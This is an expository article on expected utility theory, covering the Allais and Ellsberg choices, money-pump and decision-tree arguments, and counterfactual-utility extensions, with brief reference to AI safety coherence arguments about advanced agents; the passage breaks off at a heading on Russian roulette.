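# Regret, History-Dependent Preferences and the Coherence Arguments for Expected Utility

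## Expected utility, the sure prize given up, and the Allais and Ellsberg choices

In economics and philosophy, expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It concerns preferences between prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. A prospect's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An agent conforms to the theory if it always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.

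Many people do not maximize expected utility, and some of them would say this is because they care about what might have been. Getting nothing seems worse to them if they turned down a sure prize to gamble, and a risk they have already survived may affect what they want next. Philosophers, economists and AI safety researchers have argued against such choices with *coherence arguments*, according to which agents who do not maximize expected utility are liable to choose strategies that are worse by their own preferences. It is disputed whether these arguments still work against an agent that cares about the options it gave up or the path it took.

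The oldest illustration concerns preferences that run in a circle. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a job candidate holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 but prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays so much more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the candidate has his original contract back and is $60 poorer. Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump. Gustafsson counts one as a sign of irrationality only if the agent knew the whole series in advance, since anybody can lose money to a better-informed trader. A candidate with foresight would escape this simple series, but not some more carefully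 designed ones.

AI safety researchers have also used the argument to predict how machines will behave. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, wrote that failing to be viewable as an expected utility agent "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". (One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.) The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, set out the reasoning to attack it. The first premise is that there are theorems showing what Yudkowsky claimed. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that it will be possible to represent such agents as maximizing expected utility.

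### The four axioms and the representation theorem

The most cited theorem goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published their axioms in 1947. Its modern form has four conditions on an agent's preferences.

- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the agent finds the first at least as good as the second, or the second at least as good as the first.
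- **Transitivity.** If the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance *p* of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance *p* of Y, with Z otherwise. This holds for every prospect Z and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

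Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. Someone who was indifferent between the egg and the album would prefer the egg with the dollar, so this person's preferences have a gap. In Gustafsson's example, a person violates continuity by refusing any risk of sudden death, however small, for the chance of a second candy bar.

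By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function *u* over outcomes such that the agent ranks prospects by the expected value of *u*. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Roughly, the construction assigns utility 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. For any outcome in between, the agent is indifferent between having it for sure and some gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the intermediate outcome's utility. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a complicated prospect with its equivalent gamble, until only chances of the best and the worst remain.

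The last step also requires the agent to treat a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as identical to a single lottery with the same overall chances. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, calls this assumption the principle of compound lotteries. An agent that cares how many risks it ran on the way to a prize could object to this assumption before considering the four axioms.

The theorem does not concern losses or exploitation, which is Thornley's main complaint. It links a set of conditions on preferences to a way of representing them. Whether an agent who breaks a condition will lose out or be exploited is a separate question that needs separate premises. Yudkowsky relies more on the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which does concern dominated strategies. Thornley replies that Wald's theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.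 A commenter on Thornley's post thought his criticism was overstated, because nobody expects an English summary of a theorem to list every premise. The two agreed on the mathematics and on the need to argue for completeness rather than assume it.

The theorem also does not settle what an outcome may contain. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes the extreme case, where any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other. The axioms exclude some behaviour only once we limit which differences make two outcomes distinct. If outcomes are just sums of money, for example, the axioms exclude a good deal of behaviour.

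### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to expected utility theory in 1953. The amounts here are from Yudkowsky's (2008) adaptation in *The Allais Paradox*, which simplifies the arithmetic.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | $24,000 for certain | 33/34 chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing |
| Problem 2 | 34% chance of $24,000, otherwise nothing | 33% chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing |

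Many people choose 1A and 2B. Neither choice is odd on its own. Option 1B pays about $26,206 on average, but a cautious person may well give up the extra $2,206 to be sure of $24,000. In the second problem, both options will probably pay nothing, and a prize that is $3,000 larger seems to make up for a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower.

Together, however, the choices fit no utility function over money. Preferring 1A to 1B requires

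u($24,000) > 33/34 · u($27,000) + 1/34 · u($0).

Multiply both sides by 0.34, then add 0.66 · u($0) to each:

0.66 · u($0) + 0.34 · u($24,000) > 0.67 · u($0) + 0.33 · u($27,000).

The left side is now the expected utility of 2A and the right side that of 2B, so anyone who prefers 1A and maximizes expected utility must prefer 2A. On the scale constructed above, with u($0) = 0 and u($27,000) = 1, choosing 1A requires the utility of $24,000 to be above 33/34, while choosing 2B requires it to be below 33/34. The derivation holds for every *u*, however quickly extra money loses its value for the person.

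Preferring 1A to 1B but 2B to 2A violates the independence axiom. Option 2A is a 34% chance of playing 1A, and 2B is a 34% chance of playing 1B, with a 66% chance of nothing in both cases. Independence requires that adding the same chance of nothing to both options leave the preference unchanged, so a person who prefers 1A to 1B should also prefer 2A to 2B.

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, used a framework in which the agent starts with no given probabilities and each option assigns a result to every possible state of the world. His counterpart of independence is the *sure-thing principle*, under which states where two options give the same result should not affect the choice between them. To apply it, suppose that a draw from 100 numbered tickets determines the results in the second problem, and consider a second pair of options that differs from the first only in the last column.

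| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | $24,000 | $24,000 | $0 |
| 2B | $0 | $27,000 | $0 |
| 2A with the last column raised | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| 2B with the last column raised | $0 | $27,000 | $24,000 |

Within each pair, the last column is the same for both options, so by the sure-thing principle only the first 34 tickets count. On those tickets the two pairs are identical to each other and to Problem 1, the choice that remains for someone who learns that the ticket is one of the first 34. The raised pair has the form of Allais's own example. He offered a choice between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble in which one chance in a hundred pays nothing, ten pay 500 million and the other 89 pay 100 million. In his second choice, those 89 chances pay nothing under both options.

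Savage had made the Allais choices himself, and a table like this one persuaded him to change his mind. But the table also specifies which tickets each option pays on, which the probabilities alone don't determine. As Mongin recounts, Hagen pointed out in 1972 that the tickets can be assigned differently. If 2B pays on tickets 35 to 67, its chance of winning is still 33%, but only tickets 68 to 100 give the same result under both options, and removing them does not leave Problem 1. A *coupling* is an assumption about how the results of two lotteries go together. Choosing 1A and 2B violates independence under any coupling, because independence concerns only probabilities, but it violates Savage's principle only under a convenient coupling.

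### The Ellsberg urn

In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, as Gustafsson presents it, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person can choose a bet before drawing one ball. Many people choose a bet that pays $100 on red over one that pays $100 on black. Many also choose a bet that pays $100 on black or yellow over one that pays $100 on red or yellow.

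An expected utility maximizer would make the first choice if they thought black less likely than red, and the second if they thought black more likely than red, since yellow wins under both bets in the second pair. No single assignment of probabilities supports both choices. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs differ only in what the bets pay on yellow, and both bets within a pair pay the same on yellow.

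The Ellsberg example has no sure prize, and regret over the other bet does not explain the switch, because in both pairs the choice changes the payoff only if the ball is red or black, and then by $100. People seem to prefer a known chance of winning, which is one third in the first pair and two thirds in the second. The Ellsberg choices therefore challenge independence and the sure-thing principle, but they are a poor model of an agent that cares about what it gave up, and the Allais choices are a better one.

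### Three kinds of might-have-been

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post gave the everyday defence of choosing 1A and 2B. One said he would rather not have to explain how he lost $24,000 on a gamble. Another noted that a person who loses with 1B knows the other choice would have won, while a person who loses with 2B can suppose they would probably have lost anyway. On this view, winning nothing in Problem 1 is a different outcome from winning nothing in Problem 2.

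Some invented utilities show how the defence works. Suppose $27,000 has a utility of 1, $24,000 has a utility of 0.96, and winning nothing has a utility of 0, or −0.4 if the person refused a sure prize. Then the expected utility is 0.96 for 1A and about 0.959 for 1B, and about 0.326 for 2A and 0.33 for 2B. So the person maximizes expected utility by choosing 1A and 2B.

The defence depends, though, on what the −0.4 is for. If it is for seeing that the other option would have won, and the tickets are assigned to prizes as in Savage's table, then a person who picks 2B and draws ticket 1 suffers it too. That lowers 2B to 0.326, just below the 0.3264 of 2A, and the Allais pattern disappears. So the defence works only if the person cares specifically about having refused *certainty*, or if the loser of 2B never learns, or cannot say, what 2A would have paid.

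A phrase like "what might have been" can refer to three different concerns. One is about what another choice would have brought. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz works through a similar pair of problems and suggests describing the bad result as getting nothing and having "incurred avoidable risk". Nobody incurs an avoidable risk in Problem 2, because neither option is safe. A person can have this concern without expecting to feel regret. Schwarz imagines a chooser near the end of life whose heirs will receive the money. The draw will take place after the chooser's death, and the heirs will never hear about it. Nobody will regret the choice, but the chooser may still prefer the predictable option.

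A person may instead mind that they would have won with better luck. Someone who loses 1B had 33 chances in 34 of winning. Schwarz is right to treat frustration at such bad luck separately from the avoidable risk, because someone who received 1B as a gift, with no alternative on offer, would have given up nothing and could be just as frustrated at losing.

An agent's preference between two acts can also depend on how it came to face them. Schwarz takes an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would slightly rather give it to Ben than to Abbie, but she prefers tossing a coin to either because the toss is fair. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", she cannot be maximizing expected utility, since the coin's expected utility is the average of the two and an average cannot exceed both.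 If the coin favours Abbie, a mother who values the toss will give Abbie the treat, though without a toss she would have given it to Ben. The Allais counterpart is a person who begins with Problem 2, avoids the 66% chance of getting nothing, and now faces a choice between 1A and 1B.

One can include the toss in the description of the outcomes, just as one can include the refused prize, but Schwarz notes that this causes a problem for the von Neumann-Morgenstern construction, which requires lotteries over every outcome. A lottery that ends in the outcome "Abbie gets the treat, and not by chance" is a contradiction. An agent can hardly have a preference about it, so completeness fails.

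### What Allais defended

Allais devised his example in 1952, around the time of a Paris conference where he and two other French engineers, Pierre Massé and Georges Morlat, argued against what Allais called the American school. The dispute was over whether a rational person ought to follow expected utility. Hardly anyone there defended it as a description of behaviour, and Paul Samuelson, one of its warmest advocates, called it "rather insignificant" for explaining what real people do. Allais did not rest his case on regret, and by Mongin's account he did not mean to report a quirk of human psychology, although most later textbooks present the example that way.

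Allais thought that rationality required only a consistent ordering of one's options, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and never choosing a lottery over another that gives a higher chance of doing well at every level of prize. These requirements do not imply expected utility. To go further, he proposed observing the choices of people whom everyone regards as rational, and he gave two reasons why a very prudent person among them might make the choices in his example. The first is that certainty has a value of its own. The second is that chances can complement one another, so that eleven chances in a hundred of winning 100 million francs can differ in value depending on whether the other eighty-nine also pay 100 million or pay nothing. This second reason comes closest to caring about what would have happened had chance gone differently, since it makes the value of a winning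 ticket depend on what the other tickets would have paid.

Mongin thinks these reasons are enough to show that the Allais choices are not irrational, but not that choosing otherwise is irrational, a stronger conclusion that tempted Allais. Allais's colleagues at first treated his example as little more than an ingenious curiosity. It became central to decision theory only in the late 1970s. By then psychologists had turned it into a test of behaviour, and Allais's question about rationality was being overlooked.

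Samuelson argued directly for independence. If two lotteries give the same outcome when some event occurs, that event cannot be a reason to prefer either lottery, so the preference must depend on what happens if the event does not occur. Allais answered that Samuelson was reasoning as if the uncertainty had already been resolved. Before it is resolved, the shared outcome is still possible, and the agent may value each lottery as a whole.

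## The case that these preferences are irrational

### Savage's correction

Savage went to the Paris conference in May 1952 to present the axioms of his theory. Over lunch, Allais asked him to make two choices between gambles, and his answers violated one of the axioms (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020, *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*). Savage stated the gambles in dollars in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954).

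| | What it pays |
|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 for certain |
| Gamble 2 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Gamble 3 | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing |
| Gamble 4 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He later assigned the prizes to a hundred lottery tickets so that the gambles in each pair differed only on tickets 1 to 11, and then considered only those tickets. On them, Gamble 3 gives $500,000 for certain, and Gamble 4 gives ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He decided that he would not trade the certain $500,000 for that chance, and concluded that he preferred Gamble 3 after all. The same reasoning confirmed his preference for Gamble 1. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original answer.

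Savage illustrated how a preference can be an error by comparing himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56, who is tempted to add a radio because the total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any higher. The man then reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not pay $93.85 for a radio. The 89 tickets that lose under both Gamble 3 and Gamble 4 are like the price of the car, because one more losing ticket seems trivial next to them.

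Savage consulted his own taste at the decisive step. Someone who would gladly sell the gift for the gamble could follow the same reasoning but keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. The reasoning requires the two choices to match, but it does not determine which should change. Savage also accepted that anyone who still held the conflicting preferences after thorough deliberation would have to abandon or modify the sure-thing principle.

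Dietrich and colleagues think Savage's reasoning is sound as far as it goes. He preferred Gamble 3 on the assumption that one of the first eleven tickets would come up, was indifferent on the assumption that none of them would, and combined the two attitudes. He did this without assuming that rationality demands his axiom. Savage illustrates this step with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrat would. Surely he should buy it without waiting for the result. But Allais rejected this way of combining attitudes when the options are gambles, and Savage's report that he changed his own mind gives Allais no reason to change his.

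### A penny to switch and a penny to switch back

Defenders of expected utility therefore looked for a loss that an Allais chooser would acknowledge. Yudkowsky found one by spreading the choice between $24,000 and $27,000 over two stages. At noon he rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, at 12:05 he checks a switch. If it is set to A, he pays the chooser $24,000. If it is set to B, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays $27,000 unless it shows 34, in which case he pays nothing.

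Before noon, the choice between the two settings is a choice between options 2A and 2B. If the player survives the first roll, it becomes a choice between 1A and 1B.

Suppose the switch starts at A, and the agent prefers 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A, and will pay a penny to act on each preference. Before noon it pays a penny to move the switch to B. The die comes up 12, so $24,000 is now certain under setting A, and the agent pays another penny to move the switch back. It has spent two cents, and the switch is where it started. If the die had ended the game, the agent would have spent one cent for nothing.

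In the comments on his follow-up post, *Zut Allais!*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained why this happens. An expected utility maximizer gives the same weight to a one-percentage-point change in the probability of a prize, whatever the starting probability. An agent that gives more weight to such a change near certainty will change its mind as it learns about the die.

The agent can avoid the loss by *backward induction*, which means predicting its last choice first and working back to the present one. A reader of the original post, *Allais Paradox* on the blog Overcoming Bias, made this point by asking why they would pay to move the switch to B if they knew they would later pay to move it back. Moving the switch before noon would leave the agent with the same chance of $24,000 but one or two cents poorer, so it leaves the switch alone and pays nothing.

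But the agent also ends up with 2A, although it prefers 2B and could have had it by moving the switch once and leaving it there. The agent can't follow that plan because it knows it will abandon it at 12:05. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, calls this kind of foresight a second-best procedure, because the agent rules out some of the plans it likes most to avoid breaking them later.

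An exploiter can make money from this. The simplest of Gustafsson's money pumps against violations of independence, restated with the switch, starts with the switch at B, so the agent already has the prospect it prefers. Before noon the exploiter offers to lock the switch for a penny. If the agent declines and the game continues, the exploiter will offer to move the switch to A for free. The agent knows that it would accept, so declining the lock amounts to choosing 2A. It prefers 2B minus a penny to 2A, so it pays. Whatever the dice show, it ends up a penny poorer than if it had turned down both offers and kept 2B for free.

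The agent is paying to choose before it learns the result of the first roll. In Savage's theory, free information never has negative value, because one can always ignore it. Savage accepted that knowing could harm some people, such as a patient whose remaining life would be agony if he learned that he was about to die. The Allais chooser differs from this patient because the news that would change its choice is the good news that it can still win.

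### Hammond's theorem

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond generalized the two-stage argument into a theorem about every finite decision tree. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) restates it. A tree may contain points where the agent chooses, and points where a lottery with known probabilities or an uncertain event determines what comes next. The agent has a rule that specifies what to do at each choice point in every tree.

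Hammond requires the agent to end up with what it would have picked in a single direct choice among all the prospects the tree offered. The same must hold for the rest of the tree from any point onward. He calls preferences *prerational* if some rule of behaviour meets this condition. By the theorem, preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict form of the sure-thing principle. Hammond then adds continuity and a few technical conditions to derive expected utility.

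A small decision tree shows where the independence axiom comes from. With probability *p*, the agent reaches a choice between X and Y, and otherwise it gets Z.

1. If the agent reaches the choice, all that remains of the tree is a choice between X and Y. An agent that prefers X takes X.
2. Seen from the start, the tree offered two prospects: a chance *p* of X with Z otherwise, and a chance *p* of Y with Z otherwise. The agent's behaviour gives it the first.
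3. By Hammond's condition, the agent must therefore prefer the first prospect in a direct choice between the two.

That is the independence axiom. The tree is Yudkowsky's game if *p* is 34%, X is $24,000, Y is a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and Z is $0.

Hammond's condition applies to all finite trees, so the agent cannot reply that this one does not count. Each step depends on a different assumption. Step 1 relies on *tree separability*, the principle that a choice within a decision tree should depend only on what can still be reached. Hammond builds this in by treating the rest of the tree as a fresh decision problem. Step 2 relies on the reduction of compound lotteries, since a 34% chance of a 33/34 chance must count as a 33% chance. Step 3 requires the agent to get from the tree what it would have chosen directly. The agent with foresight fails here, because it would choose 2B directly but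 gets 2A from the tree. Hammond also requires every chance in a tree to be greater than zero. Without that restriction, the theorem would have the trivial implication that no consequence is ever regrettable.

Etchart-Vincent calls an agent *dynamically consistent* if it always does in the tree what it would have chosen at the outset. She reads the theorem as showing that an agent that violates independence must give up at least one of dynamic consistency, tree separability and the reduction of compound lotteries. An agent that uses foresight gives up dynamic consistency, while one that carries out its original plan regardless gives up tree separability. An agent could also stop reducing compound lotteries, and experiments suggest that many people don't reduce them, but probabilities in decision trees then become awkward to calculate.

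Hammond calls a consequence regrettable if it comes from a mistake the agent could have recognized beforehand, like paying too much for the car radio. Despite his title, he is not concerned with the feeling of regret. He notes that economists who study the feeling in effect make it part of the consequence.

Someone who rejects expected utility may also reject Hammond's condition, seeing no reason why the shape of a decision tree must never affect what the agent ends up with. Gustafsson relies on a weaker premise, that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could keep for free.

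### Gustafsson's money pump

The pump with the locked switch works only on an agent that prefers the sure $24,000 to the 33/34 gamble. Savage's first answers do not imply such a preference, because someone could prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 without preferring either a sure $500,000 or a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000 to the other. Gustafsson therefore built a larger pump, adapted from a 1968 argument by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, that requires only the two Allais preferences. He uses prizes of $1 million and $5 million, but the pump works equally well with Savage's.

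The pump uses the toss of a fair coin and an independent draw of one of Savage's hundred tickets. The agent starts with a package that gives it Gamble 3 if the coin lands heads and Gamble 2 if tails, which are the two gambles it likes less. In the table, "10/11 gamble" means ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000.

| | Heads, tickets 1–11 (5.5%) | Heads, tickets 12–100 (44.5%) | Tails, tickets 1–11 (5.5%) | Tails, tickets 12–100 (44.5%) |
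|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting package | $500,000 | nothing | 10/11 gamble | $500,000 |
| Same package, one cent worse | $500,000 − 1¢ | −1¢ | 10/11 gamble − 1¢ | $500,000 − 1¢ |
| Result of accepting the later trades | 10/11 gamble − 2¢ | −2¢ | $500,000 − 2¢ | $500,000 − 2¢ |

The agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. Before the toss, the exploiter offers to replace the starting package with the version that is one cent worse. If the agent accepts, there are no more offers. If it declines, the exploiter tosses the coin. After heads, the agent holds Gamble 3, and the exploiter offers Gamble 4 for two cents. After tails, it holds Gamble 2, and the exploiter offers Gamble 1 for two cents. The agent would accept either trade, because it prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. It can therefore work out by backward induction that declining the first offer leads to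 the bottom row of the table.

The later trades move the 10/11 gamble from tails to heads and the corresponding $500,000 from heads to tails, but each still has a 5.5% chance. The bottom row therefore offers the same prizes with the same probabilities as the middle row, except that everything is a cent worse. The agent prefers the middle row and accepts the first offer. It has paid a cent for a package it could have kept by refusing every trade, and it is a cent worse off however the coin and the tickets turn out.

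The comparison of the rows rests on a dominance principle. An agent should prefer one gamble to a second if their events can be paired so that paired events are equally likely and the second gamble always gives a slightly worse version of what the first gives in the paired event. Disliking risk is no reason to reject the principle, since the bad results are just as likely under the second gamble and slightly worse. Gustafsson points out that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle.

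The pump also works on the Ellsberg preferences, with the draw of a ball from the urn replacing the draw of a ticket, and "the ball is not yellow" replacing "tickets 1 to 11". The agent starts with a bet on red or yellow if the coin lands heads and a bet on black if it lands tails. After the toss, the exploiter offers to exchange the bet on red or yellow for one on black or yellow, or the bet on black for one on red. The agent does not know how likely a yellow ball is. But because the coin is fair and independent of the draw, "heads and not yellow" is exactly as likely as "tails and not yellow", so the comparison of the rows still holds.

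The agent pays at its first choice, and the series then ends. Gustafsson designed the pump this way to answer a well-known worry about backward induction, that an agent may have no reason to trust that it will be rational at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. He assumes only that the agent stays rational, and expects to, at points it can reach without choosing irrationally.

His full list of assumptions has seven items. The first four are requirements of rationality.

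- The agent uses backward induction at points that it can reach without choosing irrationally.
- It does not knowingly pay an exploiter for something that it could have kept for free by walking away.
- If it prefers X to Y, it would still prefer X after some small loss.
- It follows the dominance principle.
- Tree separability holds.
- The series of offers is possible.
- If a set of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, the set is irrational in every situation.

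Some readers of Yudkowsky's posts in effect rejected the last assumption. One said there is nothing irrational about choosing 1A and 2B, and that combining the two problems into one scheme changes the situation. Another thought a money pump made his preferences look foolish only in the long run, and a once-in-a-lifetime deal has no long run. Gustafsson answers that whether someone is rational should not depend on their situation, such as whether an exploiter is nearby. This answer also limits what he has shown, and he does not claim that people with Allais preferences will lose money or that their preferences have bad effects.

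The assumption that the offers are possible is more questionable than it looks. Suppose an agent minds getting nothing *after refusing a sure prize*. In Yudkowsky's game, it would have to refuse a certain $24,000 at 12:05 to stay with setting B. For this agent, staying with B is a different prospect from 2B, where nobody offers a sure prize, so it could never keep 2B in that game.

### Why only what lies ahead should count

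The other assumption opponents attack is tree separability, which economists often call consequentialism. Without it, the exploiter cannot count on the agent to accept the later trades. An agent that prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 in a direct choice might refuse to exchange Gamble 2 for Gamble 1 after the coin lands tails, either because it planned to refuse every offer or because of what it would have held after heads.

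The two-stage game gives defenders of expected utility a reply to Allais. He had answered Samuelson that the shared outcome can matter until the uncertainty is resolved. By 12:05 the first die has landed and the game will not end early, so the 66% chance of nothing can no longer complement anything. If it still affects the agent's choice, the agent cares about a danger that has passed.

Gustafsson argues that once the danger that justified a plan has passed, having made the plan is not itself a reason to follow it. Outcomes already include everything the agent cares about, so an agent that prefers, all things considered, to abandon its plan would act against its own preferences by sticking to it. The agent may have had an excellent reason to adopt the plan, because it expected to do worse without one, but when the later offer arrives, it prefers to abandon the plan. An agent that escapes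 the pump by changing its preferences concedes that the old ones were the problem.

The agent might instead have a basic dislike of being exploited, and turn down a trade because accepting would mean paying for something it once could have had for free. Gustafsson compares this to worrying about sunk costs. The chance to keep the original package is gone, and the agent cannot recover it by passing up an option it would otherwise prefer now. He says the same of an agent deciding whether to accept the first offer. If it can predict that it will not keep the package in any case, it should already regard the package as lost.

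Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children looks like a counterexample to separability. In Gustafsson's version, the mother favours neither child, but once a coin toss has picked Abbie, she prefers to give Abbie the treat. She seems to care about a branch of the decision tree that she can no longer reach. Gustafsson replies that she cares about fairness, which is part of the outcome. Ben getting the treat by winning the toss and Ben getting it despite losing the toss are different outcomes, so separability allows her to prefer one to the other.

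An Allais chooser might ask for the same treatment and count "nothing, after refusing a sure prize" as a separate outcome. Gustafsson would allow this only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he thinks it is irrational to care for its own sake about an option one can no longer have. The comparison with sunk costs is persuasive against someone who keeps a bad investment in the hope of getting the money back, but less so against someone like the mother, who is not trying to recover anything. So tree separability can show that the Allais chooser is irrational only when combined with a judgment about which things are worth caring about. Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory, which would place no such limits on what an agent may prefer.

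## Making what might have been part of what is valued

Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about an option one can no longer have. Several statisticians, economists and philosophers do not rule this out. They enlarge the set of things an agent may value to include what the other options would have brought, and then check whether the agent's preferences over the larger set are orderly.

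The most direct way to make what might have been part of what is valued is to treat every endpoint of a decision tree as a separate outcome, even when the money is the same. *Reexamination of Allais' Paradox, Prospect Theory, and Expected Utility Theory* (Megiddo, 2011) proposes this. In its example, a player can quit for nothing or let someone toss a coin out of sight. After the toss, the player can again quit for nothing, or bet, winning $100 on heads and losing $100 on tails. So there are three ways to end with $0. A player who quits after the toss will regret not betting if they learn the coin came up heads, and will be relieved if they learn it came up tails. A player who quits before the toss will never know. The proof that no utility function fits the Allais choices relies on every $0 having the same utility, so it does not apply to a player who ranks these endings differently.

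Megiddo admits a difficulty like the one Schwarz found with "Abbie gets the treat, and not by chance". If the description of an outcome includes its own probability, as in "nothing, when the chance of nothing was 1%", many of the lotteries the agent has to rank are contradictory, since nobody can have a 50% chance of that outcome. If we drop those lotteries, the utility function may no longer be unique.

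### Utility over the results of every option

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, avoid the contradictions by recording what each option would have brought but not how likely it was. They borrow the potential outcomes framework, which statisticians use to study causes. Each patient has one potential outcome per treatment, the result that treatment would produce, and nobody observes more than one of these outcomes.

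Suppose there are two options, numbered 0 and 1. An ordinary utility function, u(d; y_d), depends on the chosen option *d* and its result. A counterfactual utility function, ũ(d; y₀, y₁), depends on the chosen option and the results of both options. A doctor could use it to rank "died after the new drug, but would have lived without it" below "died without the new drug, but would have lived with it".

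Koch and colleagues define a prospect as a probability distribution over these full descriptions, together with any background facts about the person affected. They prove (Theorem 1) that an agent's preferences among all such prospects satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms if and only if the agent ranks the prospects by the expected value of some counterfactual utility function, which is unique apart from its zero and unit. The theorem differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's only in its set of outcomes.

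The theorem needs enough prospects that some must be ones nobody could bring about, such as giving a drug to exactly those patients whom it would save. The agent must also compare decisions across populations, as when a budget covers a programme in only one of two cities. These prospects are imaginary but not contradictory, and they are essential because choices within a single population do not fully determine the utility function. One could add to it any amount that depends on the potential outcomes but not on the decision, and the agent would still choose the same options.

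### The Allais choices over the larger set

Koch and colleagues use a version of the Allais choices from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair, and otherwise nothing. So if outcomes are described only as amounts of money, these preferences violate independence.

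A prospect over the larger set must also specify the joint probabilities of the two options' results. If the two lotteries are independent, these probabilities are as follows.

| $4,000 option pays | $3,000 option pays | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $3,000 | 80% | 5% |
| $4,000 | $0 | – | 15% |
| $0 | $3,000 | 20% | 20% |
| $0 | $0 | – | 60% |

In the second problem, someone who takes the $3,000 option has a 15% chance of getting nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000. The first problem has no such possibility, so the second is not just the first with lower chances of winning. One can write the second problem as a 1/16 chance of the first and a 15/16 chance of another outcome. But the description of that outcome includes the agent's decision, so it differs between the two options. Independence applies only if the outcome is the same for both,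 so the agent can switch options between the two problems without violating the axiom.

This shows that the axioms permit the Allais choices, but the utility function has to explain them. The descriptions contain different decisions, which would block the derivation even for an agent that never thought about forgone results. Koch and colleagues take their utility function from David Bell, one of the originators of regret theory. It adds a bonus to the money for doing better than the other option and subtracts a larger penalty for doing worse. With its one parameter set to 0.003, for instance, the function fits the Allais choices, but it also makes getting nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000 as bad as losing about $162,750.

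A much milder function also produces the Allais choices. Suppose the agent cares only about beating the other option, and wins by $1,000, $3,000 and $4,000 have utilities of 1, 4.2 and 6. In the first problem, the sure $3,000 has an expected utility of 0.2 × 4.2 = 0.84 and the gamble has 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. In the second, the $4,000 option has 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 6 = 0.95 and the $3,000 option again has 0.84.

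However, the explanation depends on how the lotteries are coupled. Suppose a single draw from 100 tickets settles both lotteries of the second problem, and the $4,000 option pays on tickets 1 to 20 and the $3,000 option on tickets 1 to 25. The 15% row of the table then disappears, and the expected utilities are 0.2 for the $4,000 option and 0.05 × 4.2 = 0.21 for the $3,000 option, so the same agent no longer switches. An agent that minds having refused a *certain* prize would switch under either coupling, but Koch and colleagues' descriptions don't obviously capture this concern, because they record what the other option would have paid but not whether it was sure to pay.

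Adding a fifth axiom, which Koch and colleagues call the *irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes*, brings back ordinary utility. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two prospects if the agent is certain to make the same decision in both, the background facts are the same, and the decision has the same chance of each result, whatever the other options would have brought. By their Theorem 2, preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if an ordinary utility function u(d; y_d) represents them. The other four axioms do not imply the fifth, so someone who thinks forgone results should not count must defend it separately.

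### Russian roulette

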